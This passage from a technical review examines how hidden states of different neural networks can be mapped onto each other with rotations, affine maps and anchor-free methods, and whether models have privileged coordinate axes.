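*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), an earlier paper by members of the same group, did fit a rotation. It mapped hidden states from five larger models to four smaller ones. Ridge maps fitted on 200 questions about common misconceptions had an average R² of 0.34 on new questions of that kind and −3.83 on arithmetic problems. Maps fitted on arithmetic scored 0.26 on arithmetic and −1.73 on the misconceptions. The paper's conclusion that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of the latent space doesn't follow from the negative R² values, which a misplaced mean would also produce. The later study also shows that the domains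 don't need separate maps.

The rotation scored −0.56 on the misconceptions and −1.29 on arithmetic, even when it was fitted and tested in the same domain. Ridge maps fitted on shuffled pairs did better, at −0.27 and −0.22. *Thinking in Different Spaces* therefore describes the models as compatible through affine maps but not through rotations.

That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison puts the rotation at a disadvantage. The ridge map can shift and rescale the data, while the paper's formula for the rotation allows neither. With centring and one overall scale, the best rotation can't have a negative R² on its own anchors. The comparison also used at most a few hundred anchors for spaces with thousands of dimensions.

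Ridge maps fitted on shuffled pairs are also an unsuitable baseline for a rotation. When the pairs are unrelated, a ridge map can shrink its output towards the mean and score close to zero. A rotation can't shrink its output, so a useless rotation between two centred clouds of equal spread scores about −1. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would have been a fairer control.

### Measuring coverage

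Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether a ridge map could carry a direction that reads particular information from a model's hidden states. They built each direction δ in the source model as a difference between averages, such as the average hidden state for positive film reviews minus the average for negative ones. Their coverage score measures how well the anchors represent this direction:

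c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

X contains the centred source anchors, and λ is the ridge penalty. S applies the ridge shrinkage described for the face tests. It multiplies the part of δ along each of the anchors' principal axes by s/(s + λ), where s is the anchors' sum of squares along that axis. The score c is the fraction of δ's length that remains after shrinkage, and computing it requires no labels from the target model.

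The accompanying proposition assumes that the two models are linearly related, y = xA + b plus noise, both on the anchors and on the prompts that define δ. The correct direction in the target model is then δA, apart from noise, while the ridge map gives δSA on average. For each axis, the squares of the fraction kept and the fraction lost add up to at most 1, so the lost part of δ is no longer than ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). Multiplying it by A lengthens it by at most ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The angle θ between the expected direction and the correct one therefore satisfies

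sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖·‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖.

If the models differ by a rotation, with or without an overall scale, κ = 1. A coverage of 0.95 then limits the error to about 18°, and a coverage of 0.58 limits it to about 55°. If A stretches other directions more than it stretches δ, κ is larger and the limit is looser.

This guarantee doesn't apply to a fitted rotation. In the three-dimensional example, the direction (4, 0, 3) has a coverage of 0.8 when the penalty is close to zero. Least squares maps it to a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the correct one, an error of 37°. The two best rotations give directions with cosines of 1 and 0.28 to the correct one, an average of 0.64. When coverage is poor, a rotation can therefore produce a larger angular error than a ridge map.

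Armstrong and colleagues tested two kinds of probe, one for correctness and one for sentiment. For correctness, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over 50 labelled questions, carried this direction to the target model, and chose the candidate answer that lay farthest along it. They did this for ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that the carried direction achieved, where 0% matches choosing the target model's most probable answer and 100% matches using a direction built from the target's own labelled examples. The sentiment probe sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and its score is accuracy. Probes built in the target models averaged 89.5%.

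| Anchors | ARC coverage | ARC improvement | TruthfulQA coverage | TruthfulQA improvement | Sentiment coverage | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | 0.31 | −66% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.30 | 57.5% |
| 5,400 general questions | 0.58 | 16% | 0.64 | 77% | 0.63 | 81.7% |
| General questions and similar material from other datasets | 0.77 | 73% | 0.73 | 82% | 0.87 | 88.6% |
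| General questions and unlabelled examples from the same dataset | 0.83 | 88% | 0.93 | 98% | 0.90 | 89.6% |

The general questions included 600 from ARC, yet the map achieved only 16% of the improvement on ARC. These anchors were questions alone, but the correctness probe is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. Adding the candidate answers for 25 questions from each dataset raised the ARC figure to 65%, so anchors need to match the format of the text as well as its topic. A direction related to refusing requests also transferred better with more relevant anchors.

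Coverage is a useful warning sign, but it predicts the result only roughly. Its rank correlation with the result across pairs of models, sets of anchors and repeated runs was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. With the general questions, ARC and TruthfulQA had similar coverage but very different improvements. The proposition bounds the error in the direction, but the effect of that error on accuracy depends on how close together the right and wrong answers lie.

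### Fitting a map without anchors

Anyone who can run both models can easily collect anchors. Someone who has only a database of vectors from an unknown model can't, and has to rely on the shapes of the two point clouds.

*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* looks for a rotation directly. Besides agreement between the two models' angles, it needs a cloud with no symmetry that would allow several equally good fits. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its shape alone can't reveal which corner is which. The method scales all vectors to length 1 and searches for the rotation that maximises the average of

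exp(−θ²/2σ²)

over all pairs of a source and a target vector, where θ is the angle between them after the rotation. It starts from a random rotation with a large σ, so that distant pairs count too, and then reduces σ until only close neighbours matter. Many starts end in a wrong alignment, so the researchers repeated the search 50 times and kept the rotation with the highest score.

The new method was tested by stitching together pairs of identical, separately trained image classifiers. The Procrustes rotation used 1,024 paired anchors, while the new method used the same vectors without the pairing.

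| Dataset | Procrustes with anchors | Matching without anchors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 31.2% |

Aligning without anchors lowered scores by at most 3.3 points. But the search for an alignment is unstable and very sensitive to its settings, and it takes about an hour to find a decent one. For CLIP and word vectors, it often still needs some anchors. Not all of the anchor pairs have to be correct. In one test on MNIST, replacing up to 85% of them with mismatched pairs from different classes hardly changed accuracy.

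*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for text encoders. It assumes that models trained on the same type of data with the same objective converge on a common structure, which can be learned without paired vectors. Neural networks translate each model's vectors into and out of a shared space, so the map is not a rotation. Training rewards translations that are hard to tell apart from real vectors, return to the original vector when translated back, and preserve the dot products between texts.

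Jha and colleagues trained it on two separate sets of a million passages, taken from Wikipedia-based questions and answers. Three of their five main text encoders share the BERT architecture, and retrieval between those three was already 99% to 100% correct without any map. The table therefore gives the range of scores only for pairs with different architectures.

| Test | Candidates | P@1 | Average cosine with the true target |
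|---|---|---|---|
| New passages from the training source | 8,192 | 82–100% | 0.74–0.87 |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 0.67–0.85 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 0.66–0.85 |
| Passages, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% | 0.62–0.78 |

The cosines hardly fall between the first row and the third, but retrieval accuracy falls sharply for some pairs. In one case, the average cosine was 0.82 but only 1% of matches were correct. As with the CLIP rotations, a high average cosine is weak evidence that a map keeps different inputs distinguishable.

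Training vec2vec is also unreliable. In a test with a fixed training budget, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy between two related encoders, but only 3 of 15 did between unrelated ones. Vec2vec needs many vectors as well. For one pair of encoders, accuracy fell from 92% with a million source vectors to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Much of this machinery may be unnecessary. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the neural networks with Procrustes rotations. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters, then pairs clusters across the models so that the similarities among them match. It uses the paired clusters to find approximate partners for individual vectors, which become the anchors for a first rotation. It then repeatedly looks for better partners and refits the rotation, averaging each new result with the previous one. Averaging different rotations can shrink some directions,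 so the final map is only approximately orthogonal.

Dar reports that this method matched or exceeded vec2vec's alignment with 60,000 vectors instead of two million, and that it runs on an ordinary processor. If a map this close to a rotation does as well as a flexible neural network, the relation between these text encoders is probably close to a rotation, at least for the kind of text used to fit the map.

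## Does the gap between rotations and affine maps show dependence on absolute coordinates?

The gap alone does not show dependence on absolute coordinates. A rotation can do worse than an affine map simply because two models arrange the same inputs in different shapes. Other tests show that many networks treat their coordinate axes specially, but those tests compare the original axes with rotated ones, and rotating the axes does not change the gap.

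Of the three scores, squared error and retrieval accuracy compare mapped vectors with target vectors without running a decoder. So only a gap in stitched accuracy could be evidence about what the decoder needs.

### What "dependence" can mean

Someone who says that a decoder depends on absolute coordinates may have any of these claims in mind:

- The decoder needs vectors in its own coordinate frame, so a rotated copy of its usual input gives wrong outputs.
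- The decoder, or the network around it, treats particular axes differently from other directions. This is a privileged basis.
- The decoder uses the length of a vector or its position relative to the origin.

Dependence on a coordinate frame is easy to show and nearly universal. Even a linear classifier, which has no special axes, needs vectors in the frame it was trained on. Without a map, the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Maiorca and colleagues scored 16% on another encoder's vectors, compared with 95% on their own encoder's. A rotation raised the score to 93%, which is consistent with this dependence because the rotation converts the source vectors to the frame that the classifier was trained on. Csiszárik and colleagues make a similar point about CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotations. Adding any rotation after a map that maximises CKA leaves the score unchanged, but most of the resulting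 vectors are useless to the target network.

The claim that a space has a privileged basis is stronger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines a privileged basis as one that gives features (properties of the input that the network represents) an incentive to line up with the axes. The incentive doesn't guarantee that they do. A layer that applies ReLU to each neuron has such a basis. Word vectors don't, so there is no reason to expect a coordinate to be more meaningful than any other direction.

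Turning the axes doesn't change the lengths or positions of vectors, so a decoder can depend on length and position without having preferred axes. For example, if a decoder fires when a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a fixed threshold, doubling the length of every vector or shifting them all by a constant can change its output.

### Why the gap can't detect special axes

Let D be the target model's decoder and choose any rotation P. Build a copy of the target model that represents each input by vP instead of v, and whose decoder first undoes the turn:

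D′(v) = D(vPᵀ).

The copy gives the same output as the original for every input, because D′(vP) = D(vPPᵀ) = D(v). But if D treats its coordinate axes specially, D′ treats other directions specially, and for a random P each of these mixes all the coordinates. We can copy the source model the same way, using a rotation O, so that its vectors become xO.

Now compare the maps. For every matrix W between the original spaces, the matrix OᵀWP does the same job between the copies:

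‖(XO)(OᵀWP) − YP‖ = ‖(XW − Y)P‖ = ‖XW − Y‖.

Each W has exactly one such partner, and the partner is a rotation exactly when W is. The smallest error over all rotations is therefore the same for the copies as for the originals, and so is the smallest error over all matrices. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared entries of W, which multiplying by rotations doesn't change either. If the map includes a shift b, the copies need the shift bP, and the stitched output is

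D′(xO·OᵀWP + bP) = D(xW + b).

Stitched accuracy is thus identical for every input. Retrieval accuracy is also identical, because P turns the mapped and target vectors together. The gap between the best rotation and the best affine map is therefore the same whether the decoder's special directions are its coordinate axes or random mixtures of them.

The proof requires a fitting method that doesn't depend on the axes. Procrustes, least squares, ridge regression and ordinary gradient descent starting from a zero matrix all qualify. Some other methods do depend on the axes, which makes them useful for detecting special axes. The earlier example with four anchors shows the difference. Its source vectors lie on a circle, and its target vectors lie on an ellipse whose long axis follows the second coordinate. The last column gives the errors after rotating the target space by 45°.

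| Map | Squared error, original axes | Squared error, target turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2 | 2 |
| Rotation with one overall scale | 1 | 1 |
| Least-squares map | 0 | 0 |
| Reordering the coordinates, with sign flips allowed | 2 | 5.51 |
| Rotation with per-coordinate scaling | 0 | 1.03 |

The first three rows don't change, so the gap stays at 2. Reordering the coordinates performs as well as the rotation only when the two sets of axes correspond. Per-coordinate scaling removes all the error only when the ellipse lies along the axes.

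Turning the space doesn't change the decoder's mistakes either. One of the decoders in that example fires when the second coordinate exceeds 1.2, and it misses one input after the plain rotation. Its copy in the turned space uses an equal mixture of both coordinates and misses the same input. The gap in stitched accuracy is the same for both decoders, even though only the original depends on a single axis.

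The main stitching tests of Maiorca and colleagues rescaled each coordinate, so their rotation scores depend on the axes. Finding out whether the axes helped would require repeating the tests with randomly rotated coordinates.

### Length, position and shape

The gap can reflect a decoder's use of length and position. A plain rotation preserves the length of every source vector and the distance from the origin to the centre of the source data, whereas an affine map can correct both. One can measure how much this matters by centring the data, giving the rotation one overall scale, and seeing how much of the gap disappears.

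Centring raised the cosines between CLIP models considerably but changed classification results only modestly. In the patching tests between small language models, the lengths of the mapped vectors hurt the affine map's results. According to Zhou and colleagues, the map made the vectors too large.

Any gap that remains after centring and scaling comes from stretching, which changes the shape of the cloud of vectors. One reason *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) gives for restricting its maps to rotations is that a general linear map can reshape the covariance of the vectors and hide a real difference between models.

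Flexible maps can also make two spaces look more alike than they are. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tested this on synthetic pairs of whitened 64-dimensional vectors with a known correlation. The maps were fitted on 50,000 points and scored on new ones. At a true correlation of 0.4, the rotation gave a similarity of 0.396 with or without an overall scale, per-dimension scaling gave 0.460, and a full linear map gave 0.498. Across all settings, the mean error was −0.004 for the rotation and +0.063 for the linear map. The comparison used no decoder, so a decoder's requirements can't explain the difference between the maps.

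### The best case for reading the gap as coordinate dependence

As the first section explained, doubling a ReLU neuron's output and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function may therefore have vectors that are stretched relative to each other, by a different factor for each neuron. A linear map can undo these stretches but a rotation can't, so stitching with a rotation may lose accuracy that a linear map keeps.

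Both networks hold the same information, and the rotation preserves every angle between the source vectors. The decoder still fails because it needs the correct value in each coordinate. The stretches also lie along the neurons' axes, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so in this case the gap does arise from how the network treats its axes.

A network without special axes can also produce this gap. In a purely linear network, the next layer can compensate for any invertible matrix, so two networks can compute the same function while their vectors differ by a stretch along any directions. The gap measures how much the stretch matters but doesn't show its direction. Attributing the gap to the neurons' axes therefore requires checking that the stretch follows them.

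The rotation also preserves less than the argument requires. It keeps the angles and distances between the source vectors, but the decoder was trained on those between the target vectors, which differ when one space is stretched relative to the other. The decoder's failure may show only that it responds to these differences.

Across many pairs of models, large gaps might still tend to occur with special axes. Testing this would require a separate measure of how special the axes are.

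### Tests that can detect special axes

A measure of dependence on absolute coordinates should change when one rotates the axes. The usual method is to compute a score in the network's own coordinates, then again after rotating one space at random. The rotation preserves all distances, so any consistent change in the score must come from the axes.

One such score is how well a permutation fits. A permutation only reorders the coordinates, so it fits well only if the neurons of the two models correspond one to one. Every permutation is also a rotation, so the best permutation can never fit the anchors better than the best rotation. If it fits almost as well, that suggests the models share axes, especially if the permutation fit gets much worse after a random rotation.

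*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) adds a further comparison, using independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible. The study applies ICA to the models' spaces, matches the resulting axes by a permutation with sign flips, and computes

(permutation error − ICA error) / (permutation error − rotation error).

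A value near 1 would mean that the data determine a set of axes that the models share, even if these are not the native ones.

Another test looks for stretches along the native axes. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) describe a useful design for this in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, although they compare hidden states of a single model under two different prompts. They fit a rotation with one overall scale, then a rotation followed by a separate scale for each coordinate, then an affine map. The second map isolates stretches along the native axes, which the affine map combines with stretches in other directions. They also put the mapped hidden states back into the model to see how its output changes.

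To make this a test of special axes, one would add a control that stretches along random directions instead. Let Z = XQ be the centred source anchors after the best rotation, and let p₁, …, p_d be any set of perpendicular directions of length 1. The best stretch factor along pⱼ is

cⱼ = (Zpⱼ)·(Ypⱼ) / ‖Zpⱼ‖²,

and using all of these factors lowers the rotation's squared error by

Σ (cⱼ − 1)² ‖Zpⱼ‖².

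One computes this reduction in error for the native axes and for many random sets of directions. Each set has d free scaling factors, so extra flexibility can't explain a difference between them. In the example with the circle and the ellipse, stretching along the native axes removes the entire error of 2, while stretching along axes turned by 45° removes only 1. The average reduction over all angles is 1.5.

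Even a clear result here would show only that the difference between the models is aligned with the coordinate axes. To test whether the decoder itself depends on those axes, one could stretch the vectors it normally receives by the same factors, either along the native axes or along random directions, and compare the loss in accuracy.

### Special axes in image networks

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, generalised the permutation test to layers of different sizes. Let xᵢ and yⱼ be the responses of neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other to the same inputs. Their score is

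s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The weights Pᵢⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1/N_x for each of the N_x neurons in the first network and to 1/N_y for each of the N_y neurons in the second. If N_x = N_y, the score is the average correlation after the best one-to-one pairing of neurons.

Fixing the totals matters because a simpler score that pairs every neuron with its most similar partner favours wide layers. In one of their examples, two networks have nothing in common, but each matches a third, larger network perfectly by the simpler score. Under soft matching, each is 50% similar to the larger network.

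They then compared convolutional image classifiers while gradually rotating the axes of one network, and the score fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers, for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for different training sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The networks' native axes therefore correspond more closely than they would by chance. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports similar agreement between networks with different training objectives, and between networks and brains.

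Khosla and Williams suggest that functions such as ReLU are responsible because they act along the coordinate axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this experimentally. When the usual activation functions were replaced with ones that favour other directions, the vectors clustered around those directions instead of the standard axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that privileged axes emerge from a deeper cause, the constraints of the task.

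Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, asked instead whether a network can work with other axes. They took a convolutional classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, randomly rotated the values in one layer just before the non-linear function, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones. In a linear network, retraining could undo the rotation completely. In this network, accuracy stayed well below 92%, and it fell further when the rotated layer was a later one. When they rotated and froze several layers in turn, the network performed about as badly as if those layers had never been trained.

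Brown and colleagues applied the rotation before ReLU, so it changes which values ReLU sets to zero, and later layers can't recover those values. If they had applied it after ReLU, the next layer's weights could have undone it.

The same study found little agreement between separately trained networks in the axes they use. Brown and colleagues paired the networks' neurons as well as possible and measured how strongly the paired neurons varied together. Making ResNet20 up to 32 times wider barely changed this measure. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones.

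This result can be reconciled with Khosla and Williams because the baselines differ. Khosla and Williams compared the native axes with random rotations of the same trained network, while Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and with a perfect match. The axes of trained networks can align more than expected by chance and still be far from a neuron-by-neuron match.

A result from Csiszárik and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They penalized the absolute size of the entries in their maps, which pushes many entries to zero, so that each target neuron is computed from only a few source neurons. With maps fitted directly to the vectors, accuracy dropped sharply once about 80–90% of the entries were zero. Reproducing most target neurons apparently requires combining several source neurons.

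A Procrustes rotation did as well as least squares on the later layers of these networks, so special axes do not always produce a gap.

### The rotation symmetry of transformers

In a transformer, the hidden state between layers belongs to the residual stream, a running vector to which each attention or feed-forward block adds its output. The residual stream differs from a ReLU layer in that one can rotate it without changing anything the model computes. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for transformers that use RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides each vector by its length. For any rotation Q:

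1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector, by Q. Every hidden state x becomes xQ.
2. RMSNorm now gives xQ/‖xQ‖ = (x/‖x‖)Q, because a rotation keeps lengths.
3. Replace each block's input matrix W_in with QᵀW_in. The block then receives (x/‖x‖)QQᵀW_in = (x/‖x‖)W_in, exactly as before.
4. Replace each output matrix W_out with W_outQ, and rotate any output bias too. A block that used to add z to x now adds zQ to xQ, which gives (x + z)Q.
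5. Replace the final matrix, which scores the next token, with QᵀW_head. This undoes the rotation, so the scores are unchanged.

This is the copy from the invariance proof, built as a real network with the same architecture, so such copies are not only a mathematical device.

Some transformers use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out one direction, that of the vector whose entries are all 1. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this dependence on coordinates by moving the subtraction into the preceding weight matrix. Learned scales for individual coordinates can go into the matrix that follows.

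Engineers use the symmetry to compress models. *SliceGPT* rotates hidden states so that some coordinates carry little variance, then deletes those coordinates. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a rotation to spread out unusually large coordinates so that 4-bit numbers can represent the hidden states. Its 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B kept 99% of the original's accuracy on zero-shot tasks. The small loss comes from rounding, since the rotation itself doesn't reduce accuracy.

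The symmetry doesn't extend to the neurons inside a feed-forward block. Step 3 gives them the same inputs as before, so their axes stay fixed, and the non-linear function still acts on each neuron separately. So whether a decoder has special axes can depend on where we split the model.

### Why language models have preferred axes anyway

A few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, even though this symmetry suggests that the coordinates should be arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values.

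To measure this without choosing a cutoff, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a hidden state would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

They then tested whether the model needed these axes. Rotating the whole trained model, as in the five steps above, changed its loss by less than retraining from a different random start would. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks, and these learned as well as the original. The large coordinates disappeared from the residual stream, but when all blocks shared the same rotation, similar values appeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks used.

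Elhage and colleagues concluded that transformers don't rely on a privileged basis, even though training tends to create one. They suspected the cause was Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step proportional to m/√v. Because Adam scales each weight's step separately, rotating the weights changes the course of training, which doesn't happen with ordinary gradient descent.

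Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each method. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value. With gradient descent it stayed at the normal value, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence for Adam's role in a small model. It also shows that two models can reach the same loss when only one has preferred axes.

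A model can have large coordinates without sharing its axes with other models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models from six families for shared axes. They fed 627 sentences to pairs of models, found the source coordinate that correlated best with each target coordinate, and measured that correlation on held-out sentences. They left out certain tokens, such as the first, because their extremely long vectors would have inflated the results.

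The average correlation was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher in the native axes in all 12 comparisons. The difference was about as large between model families as between two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starts. Khosla and Williams criticise this kind of score because it lets several target coordinates share one partner, which favours wide layers. That bias can't explain the difference, because rotating a layer doesn't change its width.

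The preference for native axes grew during training. Across five sizes of Pythia, the difference averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be one cause. Feed-forward neurons have special axes, and a coordinate of the residual stream that receives most of its input from a few of these neurons may also take on their response patterns.

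They also searched for the rotation that made the axes of two models correspond best. For every model, this rotation gave much higher correlations on held-out sentences than the native axes did. Language models therefore share too little of their native axes for a permutation to translate well between them. De Varda and colleagues note that the native axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks than in language models.
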